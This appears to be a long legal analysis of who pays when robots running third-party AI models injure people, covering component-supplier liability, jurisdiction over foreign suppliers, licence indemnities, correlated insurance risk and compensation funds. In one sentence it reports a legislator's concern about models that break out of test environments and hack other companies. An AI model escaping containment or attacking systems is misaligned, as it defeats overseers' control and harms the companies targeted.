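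In September 1996 McArthur Davis, a worker at a Sharp microwave oven factory in Memphis, reached into a press to remove scrap metal. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Komatsu had fitted the press with a light curtain, which stops the line when something blocks its infrared beam. But another company, Orii, had drawn up the layout to Sharp's specifications, and the robot that unloaded the last press stood in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. Davis settled with Orii and continued his case against Komatsu, although his own expert criticised the line rather than the press itself.

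A federal appeals court asked the Tennessee judges whether state law had a component-parts rule. They answered that it did, and that every court they had found facing the question had accepted one. They adopted section 5 of the Restatement, which makes a component supplier liable in two situations:

- The component is itself defective, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

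The rule exists because a supplier often knows little about the finished machine. An earlier court had reasoned that without the rule, suppliers would have to hire experts to examine machines they had no role in developing. The Tennessee judges also cited a case in which a worker fell into an open pit that a foundry had left around its furnace. The furnace maker was not liable, because the furnace heated and stored metal as it should and the foundry had created the pit.

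### Publishing weights, or hosting and changing the model

Model suppliers face more legal risk than press makers under the first branch of section 5. Komatsu could argue that its press worked correctly. But a robot model is meant to generate suitable movements, and the model in the Memphis kitchen generated a bad one.

A supplier that only publishes general weights can argue, as it could in Europe, that the robot maker was supposed to add the safeguards. That argument is weaker if the supplier advertises that the model works on new robots without extra training, because a robot maker could then reasonably expect safe behaviour from the weights as delivered.

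The second branch should rarely affect a publisher, which may not know that the robot maker exists. Under the official comment that the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted, providing advice or technical services for a component does not by itself count as substantial participation. A publisher could therefore answer a robot maker's questions about memory or camera formats without becoming responsible for the whole robot.

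Now suppose the Beijing supplier fine-tunes the model on recordings from the Tennessee company's robot and runs the result on its own servers. This managed fine-tuning resembles designing a component specifically for the finished product, which is one of the comment's examples of substantial participation. The comment's other examples include helping to change the product so that the component fits and playing a substantial role in choosing the component.

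The supplier could answer that the recordings are a specification, since a company that merely builds a component to its buyer's specifications is not liable under the second branch. That would reopen the European dispute over whether recordings count as instructions. The supplier could also argue that its service is automatic and that none of its staff ever looked at the robot. This is a better argument, because the comment seems to assume that people from the two companies work together. A supplier whose engineers visited the factory, placed the cameras and chose the safety settings could hardly use it.

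The second branch can apply even if the model is not defective. Suppose the model can handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds, but the robot's connection often has a delay of 400. The gripper would then close too late even if the model and the network each worked as designed. If the supplier tested the connection and recommended the hosted version, it helped create the dangerous combination.

Later changes to the model also affect the two suppliers' liability differently. American courts usually judge a product as it was when it left the seller's control. A publisher loses control when somebody downloads the weights, so it can blame changes that the robot maker made afterwards. A supplier that hosts the model keeps control of the weights. If it replaces the model in June and the accident happens in July, the owner can argue that the June version was a new product, and tests of the earlier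 version would be a poor defence. In either case the owner has to show where the fault arose, which depends on evidence discussed in a later section.

### Is a general model a raw material?

Under the Restatement's comments, basic materials such as sand and kerosene cannot be defectively designed. If a builder uses the wrong sand, the builder is responsible for the mistake. A material may have thousands of uses, and if its supplier had to study each one to write warnings, the research could cost more than the material. A general model is like sand in its range of uses, since the same weights can run a kitchen arm and a wheel loader.

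A robot model differs from a raw material because its supplier designed it. The supplier chose the data, decided which behaviour to encourage and knew that every customer would connect the output to motors. The raw-material argument is stronger for a base model that sits beneath another model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, which NVIDIA's GR00T is built on, because most people who use Qwen3-VL never attach it to a machine. The argument is weakest for a company that hosts a version of a model trained for one kitchen robot.

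*CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a California jury instruction on Justia, quotes a decision under which the component-parts defence covers raw materials only if they have no manufacturing, design or warning defect of their own. A base model with a planted fault would be more like a defective raw material, such as contaminated sand, than a sound one.

### The robot maker as a sophisticated buyer

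A supplier may also argue that it had no duty to warn a professional robot maker. American courts often accept this argument when the buyer already understands the danger. A robot maker knows that grippers can crush fingers and that arms need guards, so the supplier does not have to explain either.

The robot maker knows less about gaps in data it has never seen. A supplier that hosts models for twenty companies may have seen three other robots grip gloved hands, while the Tennessee company has seen none. The company's expertise in motors would not excuse the supplier's silence about that pattern. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court also required that a supplier's reliance on a sophisticated buyer be both actual and reasonable. A supplier that hid its test results would struggle to meet that condition.

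The argument can excuse a supplier from giving a warning, but it does not excuse a design defect in the model.

### Proving that a safer design existed

In many states the owner's design claim depends on whether she can describe a better model. An expert might propose adding recordings of gloved hands to the training data, then test the original and retrained models on the same scenes. Avoiding her accident is not enough, because the retrained model may be no safer overall if it also drops more pans of hot oil.

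Judge Learned Hand's formula from 1947 gives a rough idea of when a precaution is reasonable. A company should take it if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction in the probability of harm and L the size of the harm. Courts treat this as a guide, and they also weigh benefits that are hard to price.

The fleet of 10,000 robots described earlier has about 36 accidents a year. If each causes $50,000 of harm, and better training data costing $3 million would prevent half of them, the supplier would prevent about $900,000 of harm a year, or $4.5 million over five years, so leaving out the data looks unreasonable. A robot maker with 200 of those robots would prevent only about $90,000 of harm in five years if it paid for the same work alone. It could reasonably decline, though it might still have to fit a cheap contact sensor. Sharing a model therefore makes this part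 of a claim easier to prove against the supplier, which can spread the cost of one correction over every customer.

Old versions of a hosted model can also help the owner. If the May version handled the glove safely and the June version did not, she can point to the May version as a working alternative instead of having to devise one. A repair made after her accident is less useful, because federal courts generally do not accept it as proof of a defect. They may accept it as proof that a safer design was feasible if the supplier denies this.

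Not every state requires a claimant to prove an alternative design. In Minnesota, a claimant can make an initial case without proving one (Steenson, 1998, *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*). California also lets some claimants win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test would suit an owner whose kitchen robot broke their wrist but who cannot say how to retrain it.

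### Software as a product in American courts

If the model is not a product, the owner cannot use these rules against its supplier and has to prove negligence instead. The robot is certainly a product, and when one company sells a machine with its own software, courts seldom need to classify the software separately. In August 2025, for example, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system and awarded about $243 million against it. When a separate supplier provides the model, courts face the question of whether the model itself is a product. Tennessee's statute defines a product as a "tangible object or goods produced".

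The Restatement also starts from tangible property, but it includes other things if people distribute and use them similarly. Federal appeals courts have given mixed indications of whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopaedia of mushrooms. The court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a non-precedential decision, another court ruled that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The algorithm gave information to a judge and was not sold commercially.

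The best-known decision on generative AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot, and the court allowed a product liability claim to proceed, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The judge distinguished the design of the app, which could be a product, from the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also refused to dismiss the claim that Google was liable as the supplier of a component, the underlying language model. That ruling makes the case unusually relevant to robots.

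*Garcia*, which the library presents as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, is an early sign at most. The judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court had considered the point. In July 2025 a divided New York appeals court rejected product claims against social media companies over a 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, largely because a federal statute protects websites that publish other people's posts. The product question is simpler for a robot model than for a chatbot or a social network, because a command to close a gripper is neither conversation nor someone else's post. No American court appears to have decided whether a robot foundation model from a separate supplier is a product.

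Strict liability generally applies to products, not services, and a supplier that hosts its model, keeping the weights and charging for access, looks like a service provider. A company that adapted its model to the robot is the most exposed under section 5, but it may also have the best argument that it never sold a product. European law avoids this problem by expressly covering hosted software.

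### When only the robot or its profits are lost

Under the economic loss rule, American courts usually do not allow a product liability claim when a product damages only itself or causes only financial loss. The US Supreme Court set out the reasons in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a shipping case about faulty turbines. Commercial buyers can negotiate a warranty or buy insurance, so the Court left such losses to contract law. It also treated each turbine as one product, because nearly every machine has parts and almost any breakdown would otherwise count as damage to other property.

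Suppose a bad model update makes a warehouse robot drive off a loading dock and land on a forklift. The robot cost $60,000, repairing the forklift costs $8,000, and the warehouse loses $90,000 in profit while its other robots wait for a fix. Under the usual rule, the warehouse can claim the $8,000 in tort, because the forklift is other property. Whether it can recover the remaining $150,000 depends on its contracts.

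The warehouse may recover little under those contracts. The robot maker's terms may exclude lost profits, and the warehouse may have no contract with the model supplier. If the robot maker pays the warehouse and then seeks reimbursement from the supplier, the model's licence may rule out most liability, as NVIDIA's does for Cosmos-Reason2-2B.

States differ on whether a robot counts as other property when its model is the defective part. Under *East River*'s approach, the model and the robot would probably be one product. But in *Jimenez v. Superior Court* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a claim against window suppliers for damage to the rest of a house. If a California court treated robots the same way, the model supplier might also have to pay for the $60,000 machine.

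The economic loss rule especially weakens a supplier's incentive to prevent outages. A server failure that stops 10,000 robots may injure nobody and damage nothing, so the supplier would owe its customers only what its contracts promised.

### Bills before Congress

None of the federal bills on AI liability had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *AI LEAD Act*) and was still listed as only introduced at the end of August 2026 (PolicyRisk, *AI LEAD Act*). It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

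The bill would settle several of the questions above. It defines every AI system as a product, even when built into hardware. A model's "design" would include its training data, its fine-tuning and any unexpected behaviour, so the supplier could not argue that nobody had designed the robot to grip a glove. Strict liability would not cover harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but a change would count as substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. The exception would therefore give little protection to a supplier that invites customers to fine-tune its model.

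In a design claim, the claimant would have to prove that there was a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The text attaches this requirement to claims for lack of reasonable care and sets out strict liability separately, so it is arguable whether strict liability claims also require proof of an alternative.

The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so the warehouse might be able to claim its lost profits. The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, which would put clauses like NVIDIA's in doubt. According to National Law Review, it would cover lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm occurred earlier, which could raise objections about fairness.

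Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making a system available there. If a court had no jurisdiction over the developer, or the developer was insolvent, the deployer could be liable in its place and could then seek reimbursement. This would better protect the injured person, but a warehouse operator that had chosen a foreign model would take on much more risk.

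The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its three House sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December 2026 but had not formally introduced it, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

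The draft may do little to help the owner in Memphis. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general systems, and a robot model with about 5 billion parameters may not qualify. She may not count as a third party either, since she bought the robot. The sponsors also emphasise a different problem. In the announcement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs refers to models that break out of test environments and hack other companies. The civil penalties promised in the announcement would normally go to the government, not to injured people.

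Other proposals would also make claims easier. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is meant to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A Senate discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026).

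States could act without waiting for Congress. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has written a template for a state law that treats frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model. That exception could matter more for robots than for chatbots, because robot makers routinely retrain the models they buy. If fine-tuning on 400 recordings counted as a substantial alteration, many suppliers would avoid liability as manufacturers.

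Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, prefers a compromise in which companies that follow recognised safety frameworks are liable only for negligence and others are strictly liable. This compromise would reward careful suppliers, but Ingold accepts that mature frameworks for such robots do not yet exist.

### The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China

All four countries have strict product liability, under statutes written mainly for physical goods. None of the statutes in the table expressly lists software as a product.

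| Country and statute | Is software a product? | Component supplier's defence | Importer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Unclear for software supplied alone; the Act covers goods and electricity, including components | The defect was wholly due to the finished product's design or to its maker's instructions | Liable if it brought the product into the country to supply it in the course of business |
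| Japan: Product Liability Act 1994 | Not by itself, because the Act covers movable property; a machine with faulty software can be defective | The defect came from following the other maker's design instructions, and the supplier was not negligent | Liable as a manufacturer |
| South Korea: Product Liability Act 2000, as amended in 2017 | Unclear for software supplied alone; the Act covers manufactured movable property | The defect came from the other maker's instructions on design or production | Liable as a manufacturer |
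| China: Civil Code 2020 and Product Quality Law, as amended in 2018 | Unclear for software supplied alone; the law covers goods processed or manufactured for sale | No separate defence; general defences apply, such as a defect that science could not yet detect | No separate rule; an importer that sells the product is liable as a seller |

These importer rules work best when the foreign model arrives inside a robot. If a company in Osaka imports a Chinese humanoid with its model installed, Japanese law treats the importer as the manufacturer of the whole machine, so an injured visitor can sue a local company. If the Osaka company builds its own robot and connects it to a model in California, nobody has imported a movable object that contains the model. The visitor can still sue the robot maker under the product liability statute, but would normally have to prove negligence against the model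 supplier.

In South Korea, a supplier loses the component defence if, after supplying the product, it knew or could have known about the defect and did not take proper steps to prevent harm. This matters for hosted models because a company that receives images from every robot would find it hard to argue that it could not have known. The condition helps the injured person only if a Korean court first accepts that the model is a product.

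Under China's Civil Code, producers and sellers that discover a defect after releasing a product must take measures such as stopping sales, issuing warnings or recalling it. They are liable for additional harm if they act too late or do too little. A Chinese robot maker that learned of a fault in an American model would have to protect its customers even while waiting for the supplier to fix it.

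The United Kingdom is the most likely of the four to follow the European approach, because its 1987 Act implemented the directive that the EU has now replaced. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025, partly because the Act predates modern software and AI. Under the current Act, a person injured in London can claim against the robot's maker or importer, but it is unclear whether they can also claim against the model supplier.

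## Recovering losses from a supplier abroad

Someone with a good claim against a foreign supplier may still collect nothing. A court near the accident must have jurisdiction over the supplier, someone must serve the legal papers on it, and the claimant may then need a court in the supplier's country to enforce the judgment.

Most injured people will therefore claim first from companies in their own country. The owner of the kitchen robot in Memphis would claim from the Tennessee robot maker or the shop that sold the robot, and their insurers would normally pay. The robot maker could then try to recover the money from the model supplier in Beijing, suing in China if necessary. The owner would have to pursue the supplier there herself if the robot maker went bankrupt without enough insurance to cover her claim.

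### Jurisdiction over a foreign supplier

The US Constitution limits a state court's power over defendants from outside the state. The leading case on foreign manufacturers arose in New Jersey, where a three-ton shearing machine cut four fingers off Robert Nicastro's right hand in October 2001. The machine's English manufacturer sold through an independent American distributor and sent staff to trade shows in several states, but never to New Jersey. At most four of its machines, and perhaps only one, had ended up there.

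In the U.S. Supreme Court's *J. McIntyre Machinery, Ltd. v. Nicastro* (2011), six of the nine justices decided that New Jersey's courts could not hear the claim against a foreign manufacturer. Four of the six thought a manufacturer must have "targeted the forum", meaning New Jersey itself and not just the United States. Justices Breyer and Alito held only that, under earlier cases, one isolated sale was not enough. Breyer asked how the four justices' test would apply to a company that sells to customers everywhere through a website, and left the question open. Justice Ginsburg, for the three dissenters, objected that a manufacturer could now seek customers all over the country and avoid most of its courts by hiring a distributor.

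Ten years later the Court allowed courts in Montana and Minnesota to hear claims over cars that Ford had first sold in other states. Wasserman, in *Court rules against Ford Motor Company in dispute over personal jurisdiction*, quotes the central condition, that a company "serves a market for a product in a State" where the product injures a resident. Ford sold identical cars in both states, which connected its business there closely enough with the accidents. Tsolakidis (2022), in *Handle with Care*, reads the decision as requiring extensive contacts that systematically serve the local market. The Court expressly did not decide how to treat internet transactions.

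A supplier that only publishes weights has even less contact with Tennessee than the English manufacturer had with New Jersey. It has no distributor there, sends no invoice and may not know who downloaded the file. Under *Nicastro*, Tennessee's courts probably have no power over the supplier if one Memphis company uses the model. The owner would have a better case if the supplier had advertised in Tennessee or helped many local companies to install the model.

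Hosting creates much more contact, because the supplier has a paying customer in Tennessee and receives pictures from a kitchen in Memphis. If its model worked like π0.7, which switches to a new set of movements every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, an hour of cooking would involve at least 7,200 exchanges with that kitchen, and the supplier would struggle to argue that this was an isolated sale. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a federal appeals court let a Californian sue a Canadian company in California for knowingly placing tracking files on his phone, although the company treated users in every state alike. *Briskin* was a privacy case, and it does not bind courts in Tennessee.

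A supplier's terms can be evidence of contact. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) let customers use the service only in regions where Google makes it available, so Google can hardly argue that it reached those regions by accident. The *Robot Operating Terms of Service* of Intrinsic, another part of Google, require each robot to contact Intrinsic's servers at least once a month. But choosing the United States as a region is different from choosing Tennessee, and Nicastro lost because of that distinction between country and state.

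The householder in Stuttgart can bring her claim more easily, because German courts normally hear claims for injuries that happened in Germany. She will have difficulty when she tries to collect damages from the supplier in California.

### Serving the papers and enforcing the judgment

A defendant must receive formal notice of a lawsuit. Most large economies, including the United States, China, Germany and Japan, follow the Hague Service Convention of 1965, under which a government office in the defendant's country delivers the papers. China does not accept service by post, so the Memphis owner would have to send a Chinese translation through its Ministry of Justice and might wait a year or more. She might avoid this if the supplier had an American subsidiary, because in 1988 the US Supreme Court allowed a claimant to serve Volkswagen through its American subsidiary without using the Convention.

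Winning a lawsuit is of little use if the supplier has no assets in the United States. No treaty obliges China to enforce American judgments. In 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a California judgment because American courts had enforced a Chinese one. Chinese courts have since relaxed this reciprocity requirement, but they are still unlikely to enforce punitive damages, which an American jury may add to punish a defendant.

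A Californian court will generally enforce a German money judgment if the supplier had proper notice and the German court had jurisdiction by standards California accepts. The supplier could therefore ignore the case in Stuttgart and contest the court's jurisdiction later in California.

A newer treaty, the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, applies between the EU and the United Kingdom. The United States has signed it but not ratified it. For a physical injury, one of the treaty's main routes to enforcement requires that the act directly causing the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. If a London supplier's server sends a command that makes a robot break a householder's wrist in Stuttgart, the supplier can argue that it acted in London. The householder would answer that the robot carried out the command in her kitchen. The treaty's drafters were not thinking of hosted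 robots, and a court could accept either argument.

Persistent courts can still put pressure on a foreign company that wants to trade in their country. In the 2000s American builders put defective Chinese plasterboard into thousands of homes, where it gave off sulphurous gases and corroded the wiring. One manufacturer, Taishan Gypsum, ignored the first lawsuits. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the proceedings. It agreed in 2019 to pay $248 million, about a decade after the litigation began. Such a ban would not work on a supplier that publishes its model's weights for free and sells nothing in the United States.

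### When the local shop has to pay

Many American states have "innocent seller" laws, which protect a shop from product liability for defects it did not create. The protection often ends when the customer cannot sue the manufacturer or collect damages from it. In Texas, a shop can become liable if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, and Tennessee has similar exceptions.

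Tennessee's exception for manufacturers that a claimant cannot serve also applies when the claimant cannot serve the maker of the defective part. A robot's owner could argue that the defective part is the AI model, and that the shop should pay because the model's maker is out of reach in Beijing. The shop would answer that the robot's manufacturer is a local company and easy to sue. No court seems to have decided this question for an AI model. The owner's argument would also put the shop in the odd position of trying to prove that Tennessee has jurisdiction over the model's maker.

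These laws help the owner only if a local business sold her the defective product. They don't help if she subscribed to a foreign model online and connected it to her robot herself, because nobody in Tennessee sold her the model.

### What the suppliers' terms make the robot maker pay

A robot maker that has paid compensation often cannot recover the money from the supplier, because the supplier's terms rule this out. Some terms also require the robot maker to indemnify (reimburse) the supplier if an injured person successfully sues the supplier.

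| Published by | Terms | Supplier's liability to the robot maker | Must the robot maker cover injury claims against the supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Software Foundation | Apache License 2.0 | None, unless the law requires it | Only those that result from a warranty or other liability the robot maker chose to offer |
| NVIDIA | Open Model License, 2025 | None, unless the law requires it | Yes, if related to the robot maker's use or distribution |
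| Google | Additional terms for the Gemini API | No warranty of safety; use is at the customer's own risk | These terms contain no such clause, but Google's general API terms also apply |
| Intrinsic | Platform terms | At most the previous 12 months' fees, with some exceptions | Yes, with no cap |

The difference between the first two rows matters for GR00T N1.7. NVIDIA's developer guide describes the model as available under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0*. In *License not Apache 2.0*, Hugging Face user hrayo712 pointed out that the model's page instead named NVIDIA's Open Model License, and asked which was right. NVIDIA may have meant Apache to cover the code and its own licence to cover the weights, but the guide doesn't distinguish between them.

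If the Stuttgart company had built its kitchen robot on GR00T and the householder had recovered her €22,800 from NVIDIA, NVIDIA might try to recover the money from the company. Under Apache alone, it could not use the licence to do so unless the company had itself promised customers extra protection. The licence that NVIDIA (2025) published contains an indemnity under which NVIDIA could demand the whole sum. The company may have accepted that licence anyway, because anyone who downloads the backbone from NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* page must tick a box agreeing to it. A newer version from NVIDIA (2026), which covers the apple-moving model for Unitree's humanoid, makes the permission to use the model irrevocable but keeps the indemnity.

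NVIDIA's indemnity may not cover claims caused by NVIDIA's own negligence. Delaware law governs it, and Delaware courts want very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence. The clause covers "any claim by any third party" but does not mention NVIDIA's own negligence. A German robot maker would have to contest it in Santa Clara County, California.

The terms also conflict with some of the advertising. NVIDIA described GR00T N1.7 as "factory-floor ready", but both of its licences supply models "as is". Google warns customers that its robotics models may act unpredictably, and forbids safety-critical use in areas where "safety protocols are vital" and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Those areas arguably include a restaurant kitchen with a robot strong enough to break a wrist. Yet Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*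 exempt one such model, Gemini Robotics ER 2.0, from a ban on commercial use when customers run it on Google's enterprise platform.

Intrinsic supplies a software platform for programming and running robots, and has the most detailed terms of the four. If a fault in Intrinsic's software leads to a $500,000 injury claim, a robot maker that pays $60,000 a year in fees can recover at most $60,000 from Intrinsic, unless it proves gross negligence, fraud or misconduct. If the injured person sues Intrinsic instead and wins, Intrinsic can ask the robot maker for all $500,000. Intrinsic can also install a critical safety update if the robot maker has not done so within 15 days, so the robot maker may have to cover claims over software that it did not choose to install.

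None of these terms takes away an injured passer-by's claim. The Apache and NVIDIA licences exclude liability "to You", meaning whoever uses the model under the licence. Intrinsic goes further by requiring robot makers to include a clause in their customers' contracts that makes the robot maker solely responsible for all claims. That clause might stop a restaurant from claiming lost business from Intrinsic, but it should not stop a customer from claiming for a broken wrist, because EU law forbids such exclusions and American courts generally refuse to apply them to injuries from new products.

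An indemnity is also worth only as much as the company that gave it can pay. If the robot maker is a start-up with $2 million in the bank and little insurance, a supplier that loses a hundred injury cases will pay most of the damages itself.

### Why simultaneous accidents are hard to insure

Insurers can promise to pay large claims because most of their customers don't claim in the same year. The more independent risks an insurer covers, the more predictable its total claims become, and the less capital it needs for each risk. A shared model weakens this effect because robots that run it are more likely to fail at the same time.

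EU insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table shows roughly the total claims an insurer would have to be able to pay in a year to meet that requirement. It assumes the fleet of 10,000 robots described earlier, with about 36 accidents a year, each leading to a $1 million claim.

| | 10,000 robots | 20,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | $53 million, or $5,300 per robot | $96 million, or $4,800 per robot |
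| One shared trigger | $290 million, or $29,000 per robot | $580 million, or $29,000 per robot |

Doubling the fleet cuts the capital an insurer needs for each robot by about a tenth if accidents are independent, but brings no saving if they share a trigger. The insurer has to charge for the extra capital that a shared trigger requires, so cover costs more even though the robots have the same average number of accidents.

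A bad model update is harder to insure against than a hurricane, though both can cause thousands of losses at once. Insurers have long records of past storms and can spread the risk across places unlikely to be hit together, such as Florida and Japan. A bad update could reach both on the same day, and insurers have no comparable record of such failures. They may also not know that two customers share a model, especially if both customers' systems are built on the same base model, such as Qwen3-VL, without disclosing it.

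Policy limits can leave victims undercompensated even when the insurer accepts their claims. Many liability policies set one limit per "occurrence", and American courts often treat injuries with a single cause as one occurrence. If a bad update led to 100 claims of $1 million and the robot maker's per-occurrence limit was $10 million, each victim would receive about $100,000 from the insurance. Even if each accident counted as a separate occurrence, the total claims might exceed the policy's annual limit.

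Insurers began to exclude some AI risks in 2025 and 2026. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and matters such as defamation. The wording defines generative AI as systems that learn from data and can create content or responses, such as text or images. An insurer could argue that a robot's movements are "responses". A robot maker would answer that its customers are buying a machine that moves, not a generator of content. Settling this before buying the policy would be safer.

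In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from their policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is for policies covering things such as directors' decisions and professional errors, so it would not normally affect a claim for a broken wrist. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but he warned of a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

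Other insurers have begun to cover AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The same year, China Pacific Insurance launched a policy for humanoid robots that covers damage to the robot and injuries to other people. Such policies suit ordinary accidents, but they do not show that insurers would sell enough cover for a fault in a model that most of a country's robots share.

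### Takata's airbags

The closest historical case is Takata, a Japanese company that made airbag inflators for many of the world's carmakers. Its inflators used ammonium nitrate, which could deteriorate after years of heat and humidity and then burst the metal housing in a crash. The fragments have killed at least 28 people in the United States. The American recall covered about 67 million inflators in cars from 19 manufacturers, and recalls worldwide covered around 100 million.

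In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to fraud because its staff had given carmakers false test data. It filed for bankruptcy that June. Estimates of its debts ranged from about $9 billion to $15 billion. Key Safety Systems, a Chinese-owned rival, bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion.

| Who paid | Amount | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Takata, under the criminal settlement | $125 million | Injured people and their families |
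| Takata, under the criminal settlement | $850 million | Carmakers |
| Takata, under the criminal settlement | $25 million | The US government, as a fine |
| Seven carmakers, in settlements of 2017 and 2018 | About $1.5 billion | Car owners, for financial losses |

The carmakers' $850 million works out at less than $13 for each inflator in the American recall, so they bore most of the repair costs themselves. Several also settled injury claims directly. It helped injured drivers greatly that they could claim against a company as large as Honda or Toyota. A robot start-up with the same kind of supplier could go bankrupt before covering such costs.

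Takata also had a large subsidiary in Michigan, and the Justice Department could prosecute it. A model supplier may have no office or assets in the country where its model injures someone. Takata's fraud made its fault unusually easy to prove, whereas a flaw in a model may be an honest mistake that experts dispute for years.

A faulty model should be much easier to replace than an airbag inflator. A supplier that hosts its model can restore an earlier version within hours, whereas mechanics had to open millions of cars, and many owners never brought theirs in. But the inflators failed one at a time over many years, which gave regulators time to act after the first deaths. A faulty update could injure a hundred people before anyone identified the cause. Carmakers could also trace the inflators through each car's identification number, but nobody keeps such a register for open weights.

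After Takata was sold, a reorganised company kept making replacement inflators because the carmakers needed them for the recall. Customers of a bankrupt hosting company would similarly need it to keep running, or they could lose both their compensation and their robots' software.

### Compulsory insurance, a guarantor or a fund

Governments could require someone within reach of domestic courts to have the money to compensate victims before a robot starts work. The most familiar way to do this is compulsory insurance, as for cars. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer compensates people injured by a self-driving car and can then pursue whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If robots were insured the same way, the insurer, not the victim, would have to pursue a claim in Beijing. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators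 of high-risk AI systems, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury, but the proposal did not become law.

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers will sell it. If they exclude AI, the requirement becomes a ban on robots. If the law accepts cheap policies with low limits, they will cover a single broken wrist but not a hundred in one day. When a model's weights are open, the robot maker or deployer would have to buy the insurance, because the publisher may never have sold anything in the country. For ordinary accidents, though, this seems the most practical of the three approaches, since both the insured company and its insurer can be local.

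A local guarantor would be a bank, importer or subsidiary that promised to pay if the foreign supplier did not. The American agent in the AI LEAD Act would only receive legal papers, but the Memphis owner would not have to wait for the Chinese Ministry of Justice to deliver them. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed similar agents for foreign manufacturers of physical goods since 2009, without success. Congress probably has the power to require such an agent, because the Supreme Court held in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025) that federal courts need not observe the same limits on jurisdiction as state courts.

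Guarantees would favour large suppliers, which can obtain them cheaply. A university that gives away a model would block downloads from the country instead. If only foreign suppliers needed a guarantor, their governments could also object under trade rules that forbid less favourable treatment of imports. The size of the guarantee is also hard to set, because one that covered an average year's losses in the fleet example, about $36 million, would run out on the first day of unusually large losses.

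A compensation fund would pay victims who had nobody left to sue. The EU's product liability directive lets member states use or create such schemes, preferably without public money, when the liable companies are insolvent or no company is liable. A fund that charged $3,650 a year for each of the 10,000 robots would collect the average cost of their accidents. But it would need about 1,000 days to save the $100 million for one bad day, and the trigger would have a 63% chance of occurring before then, so the fund would need a loan or a state guarantee at the start. Careful suppliers would also complain that they were paying for careless ones, unless the charge varied with risk.

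The American nuclear industry collects most of the money for an accident after it happens, so less has to be set aside in advance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of each power station buys private insurance. If damages exceed that insurance, the owners of every reactor contribute, which brings the total available to more than $16 billion. Robot model suppliers could make the same promise, but there are far fewer of them than reactors, and a fault in a shared backbone could leave several short of money at once. A foreign supplier that had ignored a lawsuit could also refuse to contribute, unless the country had required it to deposit money in advance.

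## What a deployer can learn by testing

A restaurant that buys a kitchen robot usually can't see the model's training data, but it can run the robot as much as it likes and count how often the robot finishes a job, drops something or hits something. Those counts apply only to the model version, robot and conditions it tested. Most published tests count finished jobs, but safety and liability depend on how often the robot does something dangerous.

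### A finished job can still be unsafe

NVIDIA's guide to GR00T N1.7 describes a test in which a robot has to move an apple. The test measures how often the robot succeeds and how often the apple moves. NVIDIA recommends 100 simulated runs, or 1,000 for a stronger estimate. Neither rate would show whether the robot's arm had swung through a space where someone might be standing.

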